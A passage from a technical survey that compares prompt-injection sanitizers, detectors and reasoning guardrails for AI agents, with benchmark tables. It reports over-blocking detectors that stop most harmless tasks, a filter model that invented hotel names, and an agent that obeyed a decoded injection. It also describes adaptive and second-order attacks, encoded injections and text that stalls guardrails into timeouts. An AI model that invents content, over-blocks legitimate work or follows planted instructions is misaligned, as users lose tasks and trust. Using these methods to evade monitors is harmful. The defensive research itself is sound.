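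The attackers evaded the filter much more often than they achieved their goals. In text saved from the study, the plain version found only 41% of the tokens GPT-4 had labelled as instructions, against 75% in text from AgentDojo. The extended version found 67% and 91%, respectively. Evidently an injection with some of its words missing often fails, so a sanitizer that deletes text can stop an attack it only partly recognises.

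### False statements with nothing to delete

Suppose the person who broke into the furniture supplier's email account changes only the bank account number on the invoice and adds no instruction for the agent. The agent reports the new number, and the owner pays the thief. The sanitizer, the agent and the owner all read the email the same way.

The closest test in *PIArena* had a model answer questions from retrieved passages, some of which contained false information supporting a wrong answer. The attack succeeded in 81% of cases without a defence, 67% with PISanitizer, 78% with DataFilter and 82% with PromptArmor. With two of the four detectors, it still succeeded in 74% and 81% of cases. A third, DataSentinel, cut the rate to 44%, and the fourth, AttentionTracker, cut it to 1% but also made the model useless on clean passages. Geng and colleagues write that neither the models nor the defences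 can verify whether the information is correct. They cite OpenAI's observation that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering.

The sanitizer simply misses these false passages, and a model that reads better wouldn't help much, because nothing in them marks them as false. Lim and colleagues' sanitizer handles one common case by removing any claim that a payee's account has changed, along with the new account. Someone had to think of that rule in advance, and it covers only payments, so it wouldn't stop a false delivery date.

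### Designers attacking their own sanitizers

Geng and colleagues' PISanitizer paper tried six adaptive attacks, which are attacks adjusted to a particular defence. Each had to work on the agent's model while drawing little attention from the separate model that the sanitizer uses.

Four of the six attacks were written by hand. One repeated the injection at several places, two told the spare model not to obey, and one separated the injected words so that PISanitizer would not group them. The other two used an optimisation program to search for extra text that would lower the attention score. The six attacks succeeded in 35% to 82% of cases without the sanitizer and in at most 4% with it. Geng and colleagues found that the program had difficulty meeting both conditions, because changes that helped with one tended to hurt the other. Telling the spare model to do nothing is also an instruction,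 so the model still pays attention to it.

Datta and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on SONAR, which deletes sentences that don't fit the user's request. The highest success rate was 2.4% (five of 208 cases). Their most technical attack searched for text that would make an injected sentence appear to contradict the request less, but it didn't target SONAR's other two signals, support from the request and command-like wording. An attack that targeted all three signals might do better, and Datta and colleagues accept that stronger attacks may exist.

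Another attack alternated pieces of the injection with harmless-looking sentences. It succeeded in less than 1% of cases, but the model's score on the user's task fell to between 0.67 and 0.69 out of 1, compared with at least 0.82 under ordinary attacks. Datta and colleagues attribute the drop to the clutter the attacker added.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested their own tool-output Sanitizer with an adaptive attack, which raised the attack success rate to 30% on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, according to Lim and colleagues. Standard attacks had not worked at all with GPT-4o.

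### Stronger attacks on defences that rewrite

In the best-known study of adaptive attacks, Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences, most of them with success rates above 90%. Adaptive attacks raised the success rate against two prompt-based defences on AgentDojo from about 1% to over 95%, which is a good reason to distrust near-zero results from standard attacks. But the study doesn't measure how sanitizers would do, because none of the 12 defences removes injected text and passes on the rest. Three change the prompt, three train the model to resist, four are detectors, and two, including MELON, rely on a check the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

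*PIArena* does test three of them. Geng and colleagues had a small model rewrite each injection in ten styles, such as an author's note or a system update, to look like a natural part of the surrounding text. If none of the rewrites worked, the small model revised them, making the text subtler if the defence had caught it and more forceful if the target model had not followed it. The small model needed no access to the defence's internals.

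The table gives averages over 13 sets of text tasks, including question answering, summarising and code completion. The target model was the four-billion-parameter Qwen3. The "combined" attack is a standard attack that uses several known tricks together. The utility column gives the average task score on clean text.

| Defence | What it does | Utility without attack | Combined attack | Adaptive attack |
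|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 72% | 99% |
| PISanitizer | Rewrites | 74% | 4% | 86% |
| DataFilter | Rewrites | 63% | 22% | 58% |
| PromptArmor | Rewrites | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| DataSentinel | Blocks | 55% | 12% | 45% |
| PIGuard | Blocks | 72% | 22% | 79% |
| PromptGuard | Blocks | 66% | 25% | 92% |
| AttentionTracker | Blocks | 15% | 0% | 1% |

PISanitizer stopped nearly all the attacks in its designers' first round of adaptive testing, but very few of those in *PIArena*. On long documents from the question-answering set HotpotQA, which both papers used, the highest attack success rate rose from 4% to 82%. The target model and the attacker's goals also differed, so the new attack may not explain the whole increase. The two papers share most of their authors, so *PIArena* isn't an independent test, but a team has little reason to exaggerate the failure of its own defence.

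*PISanitizer* argued that an injection strong enough to work would also be strong enough to detect. That may not hold for the attack goals in *PIArena*, which included false notices that a service had failed or a subscription had expired. A model can repeat such a notice because it accepts the notice as true. If so, the text contains no instruction for the spare model to follow, and nothing draws that model's attention.

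The adaptive attack's success rate against DataFilter averaged 58% but varied widely. The attack succeeded in 65% to 98% of cases on the seven sets with shorter texts, but in at most 11% on four of the six sets of long documents. DataFilter also damages clean documents of that length, so it may have stopped attacks there mainly by deleting so much of the text.

The target model has four billion parameters, which is small for an agent, and a larger model might resist more of what the sanitizers let through. But on one of the question-answering sets, simply inserting the attacker's request worked on undefended models of all sizes, with success rates of 31% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 70% for GPT-5 and 92% for GPT-4o.

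*AutoDojo* (2026) reports a second test of DataFilter, by a separate group and on agents that use tools. Its attack starts from existing injections and uses a language model to improve them over six rounds, with little feedback from the target. The attack succeeded in 52.4% of cases against an undefended agent and in 33.4% against one with DataFilter. The best of four earlier adaptive attacks succeeded in only 5.7% of cases against DataFilter. Two of the defences that don't rewrite content did better than DataFilter in the same comparison. The new attack succeeded in 28.0% of cases against the detector PIGuard and in 7.7% against Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls.

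One of those four earlier attacks was *PISmith* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, rewarding it for injections that work. Its main example target is a model trained to resist injections, not a sanitizer. Lim and colleagues later replayed its attacks against SPILLWAY, where 0.6% succeeded, compared with 56.8% against the undefended agent. They also replayed 389 injections that *AutoDojo*'s method had optimised against Progent. None succeeded, though four of those cases had helped Lim and colleagues write their rules. Neither test was adaptive, because nobody had adjusted the attacks to SPILLWAY. In a separate set of banking attacks optimised against another defence, 1.4% succeeded against SPILLWAY.

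The successes of these automated attacks are hard to sort into misses and differentials, because the attacking program keeps whatever works, regardless of why. Most of the *PIArena* successes look like misses, since the rewritten injections were ordinary, readable prose that a sanitizer's model should understand about as well as the agent's does. A shared parser removed most of the differences between HTML sanitizers and browsers, but a sanitizer that read these injections exactly as the agent did would still have to recognize that a plausible note or notice came from an attacker.

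## What an agent sanitizer can break or add

Browser filters let attackers harm pages that had been safe, and published work shows that sanitizers for AI agents can cause new harm too. They have invented text and deleted data that the user needed. In one case, a sanitizer translated a coded instruction into plain English, and the agent then obeyed it. But nobody appears to have shown that an attacker can choose what an agent sanitizer removes from a page, which was the central fault of the browser filters.

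### Text that nobody wrote

Early versions of DataFilter made up text after deleting an injection. Wang and colleagues attributed this to the model's original training, which had trained it to produce a likely continuation of the preceding text.

They therefore added training examples in which the correct copy ends abruptly. If $x_a$ is a harmless text and $v$ an injection, the filter's input and the correct output are

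$$x = \text{truncate}(x_a) + v, \qquad x_{\text{clean}} = \text{truncate}(x_a)$$

The injection goes at the end here for simplicity. Of the examples with an injection, 65% keep all of the harmless text, 10% have its last third cut off, and 10% have its last half cut off. The other 15% have all of it removed, so the correct output for those is empty.

The early model also sometimes repeated text endlessly. It was supposed to produce an end marker when it finished, but the same marker appeared in its input. Wang and colleagues gave the filter a new marker that appears only at the end of its output.

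The main DataFilter results don't include how often the finished filter still adds words. With DataFilter, the agent completed only about two fewer AgentDojo tasks, so serious inventions were probably rare there. But the task score wouldn't reflect an invented sentence that didn't make the agent fail.

*Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a precaution against a model adding content while it removes injections. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to strip the injections from a collection of attack emails, which gave them harmless emails for a test. They told the model not to "pad, expand, or invent content", to leave fragments as fragments, and to return nothing if an email contained only an attack. They were preparing test data rather than defending an agent, and the instruction doesn't show that the model had invented anything.

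The clearest case in a finished system comes from Bhagwatkar and colleagues' Minimizer, which edits what the agent sends to a tool. Nobody was attacking the agent. A user wanted hotels in Paris and London within a budget, and the agent was about to look up the prices of four hotels by name. The Minimizer replaced them with four famous hotels, including the Ritz and the Savoy. The reason given in its output was that it couldn't judge whether the original hotels were suitable, so it had chosen highly rated ones. In another call for the same task, it replaced four real entries with "Paris Hotel" and "London Hotel". The Minimizer filters outgoing data, so this isn't direct evidence about a tool-output sanitizer, but both filters use a general-purpose model to write an edited copy.

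### A coded instruction in plain English

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also tried to get a standard AgentDojo attack past their tool-output Sanitizer by encoding it. The Sanitizer detected and removed most of the encodings, and the model's interface didn't support some others. With one encoding that is rare on the internet, the Sanitizer flagged the unusual characters as a possible danger, but then decoded the passage and put the plain English into the cleaned hotel reviews. The agent read it and booked the attacker's choice of hotel.

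jsdom similarly turned harmless text into a script, but Klein and Johns had checked that the original text was inert in a browser. Bhagwatkar and colleagues' example has no such check, so it's unclear whether the agent would have obeyed the encoded text anyway. If so, the attack bypassed the Sanitizer; otherwise, the Sanitizer created it. The Sanitizer ran on GPT-4o, so that model could evidently read the encoding, but a model can read a passage without acting on it. A sanitizer that only deletes could have missed the passage but couldn't have translated it.

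### Lost data

Bhagwatkar and colleagues looked at nine AgentDojo tasks that the agent failed more often when the Sanitizer was used, even though there was no attack. In seven, the agent had all the information it needed but made a mistake of its own. In the other two, the Sanitizer had removed information the agent needed.

One user had moved house and wanted the agent to update an address, arrange rent payments to a new landlord and refund a friend. When the agent looked up the user's own bank account number, it didn't match the landlord's. The Sanitizer treated the mismatch as a possible attempt to redirect money and returned an empty result. The other user asked the agent to read a car rental bill and pay it. The Sanitizer flagged the bill as unsafe, although the bank transfer it requested was the payment the user wanted to make.

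Losing two tasks out of 97 is a small loss, but an appendix reports no false positives at all for the Sanitizer, which evidently doesn't cover these runs. The account number case also shows a drawback of giving a sanitizer the user's request. DataFilter needs the request to recognise harmless to-do lists, but here the Sanitizer compared the data with the request and drew the wrong conclusion. A filter like CommandSans, which looks only for instructions to an AI, would probably have left a bare account number unchanged.

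Fixed rules can lose data by design. Lim and colleagues use a rule to block false changes to a payee's account, but it also removes the notice when a supplier really has changed banks. When their sanitizer finds a clause addressing the agent, it keeps everything before the clause and may remove the rest of the tool output. A sentence planted above the delivery date in the furniture supplier's email could therefore cause the sanitizer to remove the date too.

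Zscaler's *Output Sanitization* gives the editing rules of a commercial product, a server through which AI agents read and change settings in Zscaler's security services. By default, the server edits every tool result:

- It removes invisible characters.
- It removes all HTML tags and comments, but keeps the printable text.
- It removes the addresses of embedded images and rewrites links so that each address follows its text in brackets.
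- It changes the label on a block of code if the label contains a word such as "system" or "function", but keeps the code.

Some of these edits alter legitimate text. The list of invisible characters includes two that Persian and several Indian languages use in ordinary spelling, and one of them also joins the parts of many emoji. Zscaler reports no harm from this, and there may be little harm in a short description of a firewall rule. The server doesn't change the names of data fields, because that would break programs that look up data by name. It also leaves ordinary written instructions in place, including plainly worded injections.

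*CausalArmor* (2026) tries to limit such losses by waiting to clean content until the agent proposes a suspicious action. It identifies the passages that led to the proposed tool call and has a language model clean only those. The cleaning model also receives the user's request and a description of the tool, which should help it separate the injection from nearby facts. By then the agent has read the injection and may have reasoned from it, so CausalArmor also hides the agent's earlier reasoning.

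### How close is the cleaned text to the original?

Task scores detect lost content only when the loss makes an agent fail. Das and colleagues also compared the sanitized text with the clean originals, using 992 samples from SEP, the benchmark of stray instructions. Of these, 82% matched exactly. Exact matching treats a lost comma like a lost paragraph, so they added two scores that give partial credit.

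ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order. In its usual form, if the sanitized text has $n_s$ words, the original has $n_o$, and the longest sequence of words found in both (allowing gaps) has $m$, then

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2m}{n_s + n_o}$$

BERTScore instead uses a language model to match words by meaning, so a good paraphrase scores well. This difference matters less for CommandSans, which can't paraphrase. Its plain version scored 0.95 on ROUGE-L and 0.96 on BERTScore, and its extended version scored 0.92 and 0.94.

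These averages look high, but most of the texts were identical to the originals and scored 1. For the extended version, the remaining 18% must have averaged about

$$\frac{0.92 - 0.82}{0.18} \approx 0.56$$

on ROUGE-L, so the changes to those texts were often substantial. Even a high score doesn't guarantee that the important words survived. If the furniture supplier's email has 60 words and loses the seven in "on 12 May instead of 5 May", it still scores 0.94.

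It isn't clear what caused the mismatches. Das and colleagues say they compared sanitized samples with the originals from before the stray instruction was inserted. If so, a mismatch could mean either that the sanitizer removed other words or that it left part of the instruction. But the results for their comparison model, which looks for malicious injections, don't fit this description. That model cut the success rate only from 68.25% to 65.12%, so it must have left most of the stray instructions in place, yet 95% of its outputs reportedly matched the clean originals. The scores may instead come from texts with nothing inserted, in which case CommandSans altered nearly a fifth of the texts it should have left alone.

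### Code left behind after the cut

A sanitizer can also remove exactly what it looks for and still leave something harmful. CommandSans left the malicious code in BIPIA's questions about code, and attacks on those questions succeeded almost as often as without a defence. For questions about email, however, its plain version cut the attack success rate from 68.5% to 5.5%.

The code would have reached the agent even without CommandSans, so this is a bypass. The filter treats text as dangerous if it instructs an AI system, but code instructs a computer, so training the filter to recognise such instructions better wouldn't fix the problem.

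In AgentDojo's travel setting, with GPT-4o as the agent's model, attacks succeeded in 16 of 140 cases without a defence and in 31 with the plain version of CommandSans. The agent's utility under attack fell from 64% to 39%, although its utility without an attack stayed at 65%. Das and colleagues don't discuss the rise in successful attacks, which disappeared with the extended version and didn't occur with Claude or Gemini. It may reflect variation between runs, but it could also mean that CommandSans made some attacks succeed that would otherwise have failed.

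### Giving orders to the sanitizer

When a developer asks a general-purpose language model to clean an email, the model receives the developer's instructions and the attacker's text in the same input. The attacker can therefore try to instruct the sanitizer as well as the agent. Das and colleagues give an example in which an email told any model looking for instructions to skip a certain passage, and GPT-4 left the real injection in that passage unmarked. This example shows that a second-order injection can work, but it doesn't show how often one does.

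Datta and colleagues write that models asked to paraphrase untrusted text frequently carry out the task injected in it instead, which would put the attacker's chosen output into the supposedly clean copy. The small models in CommandSans and SONAR avoid this because they can't carry out instructions, although an attacker can still make them produce wrong labels or scores.

Simpler models have a weaker understanding of text. Wang and colleagues recommend larger models for filtering because these are better at judging whether a sentence is malicious in context. They trained DataFilter to copy or delete text rather than follow it, then wrote attacks addressed to the filter. Some contained instructions to stay inactive, and others contained instructions to treat the injection as clean data. On AgentDojo, these attacks succeeded in 15.7% of cases without a defence and never with DataFilter. On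 SEP with GPT-4o, DataFilter cut the success rate from 72.2% to 1%.

An automated attack that repeatedly rewrote its injections did much better, succeeding in 83% of AgentDojo cases against DataFilter and 93% against PromptArmor. Wang and colleagues found that successful injections could look like a necessary step in the user's task, which let them get past the filter without containing any instructions to it.

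Deception also dominates Bhagwatkar and colleagues' tests of second-order attacks, which they ran on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. They wrote seven templates, most of which make an injection look like routine or trusted information. Some add an obvious fake attack to draw the filter's attention, and one tells the filter to skip a passage. They used these templates only where a standard attack had failed, and followed them with an adaptive attack where the templates failed too:

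| Defence | Standard attack | Added by second-order templates | Added by adaptive attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8% | 64% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Tool-output Sanitizer | 0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30% |

The overall figures combine attacks that give the filter direct orders with attacks that disguise the injection, so they can't show how much of the damage came from the filter following instructions. These attacks are also bypasses, since the attacker aimed to get an injection through to the agent. A second-order injection would create a new harm if it made the sanitizer alter legitimate text, but no published attack on an agent appears to have done this.

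One response is to test the sanitizer on every document. *No More, No Less* (2026) describes SIC, a defence that adds a harmless instruction about cleaning windows to the end of each tool output, then has a model rewrite the whole text without instructions. If the added instruction survives, SIC treats the rewriting model as compromised by an attacker and stops the agent. The model could remove that instruction but miss others, so a detector also checks the rewritten text. When either check fails, SIC blocks the content, and the user loses the main benefit of a sanitizer.

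### Can an attacker choose what disappears?

Browser filters removed a page's own scripts when attackers copied them into a link. The agent sanitizers described here don't compare a page with a request, so copying a legitimate sentence from an email wouldn't by itself make them delete the original.

Attackers can still influence the surrounding text, and some sanitizers deliberately remove more than the suspicious words. SONAR removes harmless sentences that fall between suspicious ones, and Lim and colleagues' sanitizer can remove the rest of a tool output. There seems to be no published attack that uses either rule, or any other feature of an agent sanitizer, to delete legitimate content the attacker chooses.

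In the closest published experiment, Datta and colleagues alternated pieces of an injection with harmless-looking sentences. Lost sentences or the added clutter could explain the model's lower score on the user's task, but the attack aimed to get the injection past SONAR, not to delete anything.

Deletion can also change meaning by joining words that were originally apart, as DOMPurify's deletions did with template code. No equivalent attack on an agent sanitizer appears to be public. CommandSans and SONAR both join the remaining text after a deletion, so the agent has no sign that anything was removed there.

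Lim and colleagues replace injected instructions with a placeholder, which keeps the neighbouring passages apart and can alert the agent that something is missing. The placeholder doesn't restore lost data, and nobody seems to have tested whether agents work better with placeholders than with unmarked deletions.

They also keep the removed text outside the agent's context, as evidence. Their system includes a judge, a language model that reviews some actions that fixed rules have refused. Without the sanitizer, the judge approved a transfer to the attacker's account because the user had asked the agent to pay a bill. With the sanitizer, the judge never reviews a payment to an account found in the removed text. The system builds its list of trusted addresses and accounts from the unedited tool output, so a mistaken cut doesn't remove a genuine address from the list. It can still stop a genuine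 payment that the judge could otherwise have approved, if the account isn't on the list.

### Editing code without breaking it

Removing a sentence from an email usually leaves it readable, but a small change to a program can stop it from working. *CodeSentinel* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a sanitizer for code that AI models read from places such as public repositories. Attackers can hide text meant for a model in comments, quoted strings, variable names, or code that never runs.

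CodeSentinel parses the code into a tree and checks these parts in three stages, skipping later checks for anything it has already flagged:

1. It looks for suspicious phrases, invisible characters, and blocks that seem designed to attract a model's attention but have little connection to the main program.
2. It uses a small local model to find fragments that are unusually improbable in their context.
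3. It neutralises one remaining suspicious part $n$ at a time and measures how much the local model's predictions change:

$$s_3(n) = \text{JSD}\left(\pi(X), \pi(X^{(n)})\right)$$

Here $X$ is the full input, $X^{(n)}$ is the input with that part neutralised, and $\pi$ is the local model's probability distribution for its next output. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. A large value means a seemingly unimportant comment or name strongly influences the answer.

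CodeSentinel then deletes or replaces the flagged parts, but only in the copy that the model reads. The developer's files stay unchanged, so a bad edit can't directly break the working program. However, if an agent rewrites a file after reading the edited copy, it may save the sanitizer's changes along with its own.

A stricter mode replaces a string only with another of a compatible type and renames a variable everywhere the name applies. It then reparses the code and rejects any edit that broke the syntax. DataFilter's separate handling of JSON fields is a related precaution. There's no equivalent test for an ordinary email, because an email can lose its most important sentence and still be grammatical.

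Sanitized code can also remain syntactically valid but behave differently. Cheng and colleagues found that sanitizing clean code did not change the share of programs that compiled on two sets of programming problems, but on one of them, MBPP, the share that passed the tests on the first attempt fell by 6.23 percentage points. In a code completion test, fewer results matched the expected text exactly, though the results remained similar overall.

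CodeSentinel also reduced the attack success rate, from 27.11% to 7.72% with Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 18.32% to 5.81% with GPT-5.1-Codex-mini. Cheng and colleagues tested whether an attacker could distract the filter by adding 20 odd but harmless pieces of code to use up its limited number of third-stage checks. The filter's detection score fell from 0.82 to 0.74. An attacker can therefore influence which code this sanitizer checks, but the aim was again to bypass the filter, and the decoys were the attacker's own text.

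### Browser faults and agent evidence

| Fault | Record from browsers and HTML | Evidence from agents | Status in agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter adds something of its own | Internet Explorer's filter inserted a caret that let an attacker's script run | Early DataFilter models made up text, according to Wang and colleagues; the Minimizer built by Bhagwatkar and colleagues invented hotel names | Observed without an attacker |
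| The filter makes harmless text active | jsdom decoded inert text, which then ran as a script | Bhagwatkar and colleagues' Sanitizer decoded an instruction that the agent obeyed | Demonstrated in an attack, though it may be a bypass |
| The filter loses legitimate content by mistake | All 11 HTML sanitizers that Klein and Johns tested removed or mangled harmless input | Bhagwatkar and colleagues' Sanitizer deleted the user's own account number | Observed without an attacker |
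| An edit damages the content's structure or function | Internet Explorer's filter changed how the browser parsed a page | DataFilter could produce invalid JSON when filtering whole records; clean code passed fewer tests after CodeSentinel edited it, according to Cheng and colleagues | Observed without an attacker |
| An attacker chooses legitimate content for the filter to delete | Attackers disabled a page's own scripts by copying them into a link | None | Not found in public work |
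| A cut joins harmless pieces into something harmful | DOMPurify's deletions completed an expression that Vue 2 ran | None | Not found in public work |
| The filter removes its target but leaves other harmful content | Chrome's filter couldn't examine scripts that never passed through the HTML parser | CommandSans removed instructions but left malicious code, as Das and colleagues found | Demonstrated in an attack, as a bypass |
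| The filter follows an attacker's instructions | None, because the filters used fixed rules | GPT-4 left an injection unmarked when Das and colleagues used it to label instructions | Demonstrated in an attack, as a bypass |

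## What blocking costs and how it can be abused

A detector can't introduce errors into content, such as a made-up hotel or a broken line of code, because it either passes the content on unchanged or withholds all of it. But when it mistakes harmless content for an attack, the user's whole task can fail. Attackers can also trigger a block on purpose. Some newer guardrails reason at length before deciding whether to block, and attackers can exploit this to slow them down.

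### A detector that stopped nearly every task

Das and colleagues compared CommandSans with Sentinel, a detector released in 2025. On AgentDojo, Sentinel cut attack success to zero for all three agents, at this price:

| Agent's model | Tasks completed without attack, no defence | Tasks completed without attack, with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.07% | 7.22% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.66% | 8.25% |
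| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.38% | 9.28% |

In this test, one flagged output ended the task, and most tasks need several outputs. With GPT-4o, the agent finished four of the 16 banking tasks, two of the 40 office tasks, one of the 21 Slack tasks and none of the 20 travel tasks. The attack success rate of zero is therefore weak evidence of how well Sentinel recognises attacks.

The same detector, Sentinel, behaved quite differently on two other benchmarks. On SEP, attack success barely moved, from 68.25% to 67.54%, so Sentinel must have flagged very little. On Agent Security Bench, which simulates agents in ten fields such as finance and online shopping, GPT-4o's utility without an attack fell only from 73% to 61.75%, and Claude's from 93% to 90%. The AgentDojo figures describe one detector in one set-up, and a filter that stops nine tasks in ten is unlikely to be deployed. Das and colleagues were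 also promoting a rewriting defence.

### Fifteen detectors on harmless tool outputs

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, had no rival defence to promote and measured false alarms more directly. AgentDojo lists the tool calls that solve each of its 97 tasks. Liu ran these calls without a language model or an attack, which produced 339 harmless outputs, and gave them to fifteen detectors. A task counted as stopped if the detector flagged any of its outputs. Six of the detectors show the range:

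| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks stopped | AgentDojo injections caught at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M), from Meta | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 0.9% | 3.1% | 61.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% |

The worst detectors flag harmless text. PIGuard, for example, gave the message "Password updated" the highest possible suspicion score. The best detectors blocked almost no harmless content, and their false-alarm rates were similarly low on τ-bench's customer-service records.

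Sentinel is one of the good detectors here, although it appears to be the one that did so badly for Das and colleagues. (*CourtGuard* (2025) identifies Sentinel as a product of the company Qualifire and cites the same paper for it.) The format of the text may explain part of the difference. Liu found that removing the field labels from AgentDojo's records cut PIGuard's false alarm rate from 20% to 6.7%. Telling another detector, Sheltron, that its input was a tool result cut its rate from 28.6% to 10.6%. A developer who tests a detector on ordinary prose, or on records in another format, may therefore learn little about how it will behave in their own agent.

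Liu used only standard attacks and treats the detection rates in the last column of the table as upper bounds. The rates also vary by benchmark. Horizon-Labs caught every injection on τ-bench but only 37.7% on BIPIA, while PIGuard, whose training data included BIPIA emails and tables, caught 95.1% there. A current detector can therefore raise few false alarms and still miss many injections.

### How small error rates add up

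Suppose a detector wrongly flags each harmless output with probability $p$, independently of the others. A task with $n$ outputs then finishes without a false alarm with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a detector has a 2% false-alarm rate and checks 20 outputs in a task, the chance of no false alarm is $0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$, so it would wrongly stop about a third of such tasks. At a 0.1% rate, the chance rises to $0.999^{20} \approx 0.98$. Liu's 1% threshold would let about 82% of these tasks through. To wrongly stop no more than one task in a hundred, the detector could raise only about one false alarm per 2,000 outputs.

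AgentDojo tasks are shorter, averaging 3.5 outputs in Liu's test. The formula predicts that about 71% of tasks would stop with either ProtectAI v2 or PIGuard, while Liu measured 69.1% for ProtectAI v2 and 59.8% for PIGuard. The formula somewhat overestimates how many tasks stop because false alarms aren't independent. An output that sets off a detector once will probably do so again, and false alarms tend to cluster in the same tasks.

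For Sentinel to cut GPT-4o's completed tasks from 69% to 7%, it would have to flag nearly half of all outputs at 3.5 outputs per task. A live agent makes more calls than the ideal solution needs, but even at ten outputs per task, Sentinel would have to flag about a fifth of them, and Liu measured a rate of 0.9%. Extra calls can't explain a gap that large, so the format, the settings or the version of the detector are likelier causes.

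### Blocks that an attacker wants

A denial-of-service attack makes a system unavailable to its users. If a detector correctly catches a planted sentence and withholds the whole page, anyone who can add a sentence to a page can hide that page from the agent. On Agent Security Bench, Sentinel cut utility under attack to zero for both models that Das and colleagues tested. GPT-4o completed 69.25% of the tasks under attack without a defence and 68.75% with the extended version of CommandSans, while Claude completed 94% and 94.5%. This weakness is probably the best argument for rewriting pages instead of blocking them, because it affects even a detector that never raises a false alarm.

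An attacker can also make a guardrail reject harmless content, as attackers did with the browser filters. *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025; first released in 2024) tested this on Llama Guard 3, Meta's filter for unsafe requests. A short, harmless-looking string made the filter block over 97% of a user's requests. The attacker needed the filter's parameters, which are public, and a way to alter the template that the user's software wraps around each request, for example through a flaw in that software. Someone who only writes a web page can't alter that template, so the study is best read as early proof that attackers can induce false positives in language-model filters too.

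Attackers used Chrome's block mode mainly to learn what was on a page. The newer work on agents concerns how long the guardrail takes.

### Guardrails that reason before they judge

Sentinel takes about 0.02 seconds to produce a score, according to *CourtGuard*. A newer kind of guardrail is a language model that reads the user's task, the content so far and the agent's proposed action, writes an analysis, and gives a verdict. The agent usually has to wait for that verdict.

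Blocking has drawbacks even when nobody is attacking. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested guardrails that predict the consequences of each action and can block it. On office-type workflows, the agents followed safety rules more closely with all four models, but used 6.3 times as many tokens. The task-completion score fell from 85.69 to 77.26 with GLM-5.3-Flash and from 89.81 to 85.15 with GPT-5.6-Terra, and hardly changed with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

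An attacker can make a guardrail use far more computation. In June 2026, Zhou, Wang and colleagues showed in *From Shield to Target* that text planted in ordinary content could keep a guardrail reasoning long after it should have reached a verdict. They developed the text against one open model and tried it on eight guardrail models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen. The guardrails' reasoning became 13 to 63 times as long. Six earlier methods for slowing language models made it at most 1.2 times as long.

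They then tested four kinds of agent:

| Agent | Guardrail | Largest increase | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team of agents (LangGraph) | NeMo Guardrails checks messages between agents | 148 times the delay | One check took over 12 minutes |
| Web agent (BrowserGym) | WebGuard checks each action | 131 times the delay | The average step went from 1.3 to 35 seconds |
| Coding agent (OpenHands) | The agent's own model rates each action's risk | 36 times the reasoning tokens | False high-risk ratings that would block legitimate work |
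| Desktop agent (OSWorld) | ShieldAgent makes three checks per action | 14 times the delay | One action's checks went from 12 to 179 seconds |

The 148 figure is a worst case. In the same setting, the average delay for the most effective route was about ten times the normal one. To get the desktop result, Zhou and colleagues had to force ShieldAgent to continue past the brief analysis after which it normally stops. Someone who can only plant text couldn't do that, so the result looks to me like better evidence for short verdicts than against them.

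The damage can spread beyond the agent that read the text. When several agents shared one guardrail, a single slow check cut the group's throughput by 23% and kept the other agents waiting for about two minutes. In a coding project, a planted file slows every later session that reads it.

### Timeouts and other remedies

The obvious remedy is a time limit, but then the developer has to decide what happens when the limit runs out. Zhou and colleagues gave the web agent ten shopping tasks with a limit of 30 seconds per check:

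| Condition | Tasks completed | Checks that timed out |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 0 |
| Attack, no time limit | 4 of 10 | 5 |
| Attack, allow the action after 30 seconds | 6 of 10 | 17 |
| Attack, block the action after 30 seconds | 3 of 10 | 34 |

With only ten tasks, a difference of one or two completions means little, but the individual actions show that an attacker who causes timeouts can either get actions through without review or stall the agent. When the guardrail allowed actions after a timeout, the agent filled in payment details and placed an order while ten checks timed out. When it blocked them instead, it refused 34 of 55 actions.

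Putting an ordinary injection detector in front of the guardrail didn't help either. It gave the planted text a score below 0.001, because the text reads like fluent safety analysis. Zhou and colleagues also argue that using a more capable guardrail makes the problem worse, since it follows the planted structure more faithfully, but their results are mixed. In the web test, the slowdown was 27.6 times with GPT-4o-mini but only 6.9 times with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. They suggest training guardrails to resist such text, but they haven't tested this.

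A guardrail's design can limit its exposure. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks the actions of the company's coding agent in place of the user. It first gives a one-word answer and reasons only about actions that this first check flags. It also sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so text planted in a web page doesn't reach it directly. Anthropic chose this to stop injections from influencing the verdict, but it should also make the classifier harder to stall. (Zhou and colleagues cite auto mode as an example of an agent rating its own actions, which doesn't match Anthropic's description.)

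### What a blocked agent does next

A block doesn't have to end the task, though so far it mostly has. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal as a tool result, with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the system stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the run if no user is present.

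On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%. By the formula above, a session with 100 such calls would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm. A false alarm usually leads to just one retry; if it ended the session, few people would leave the feature on. The second, slower check cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17% in a small set of 52 real cases.

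Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that about 10% of one customer's sessions contained a refusal, and cites this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a 0.4% false-alarm rate, false alarms alone would cause a refusal in about 10% of sessions if each session had about 26 checked actions.

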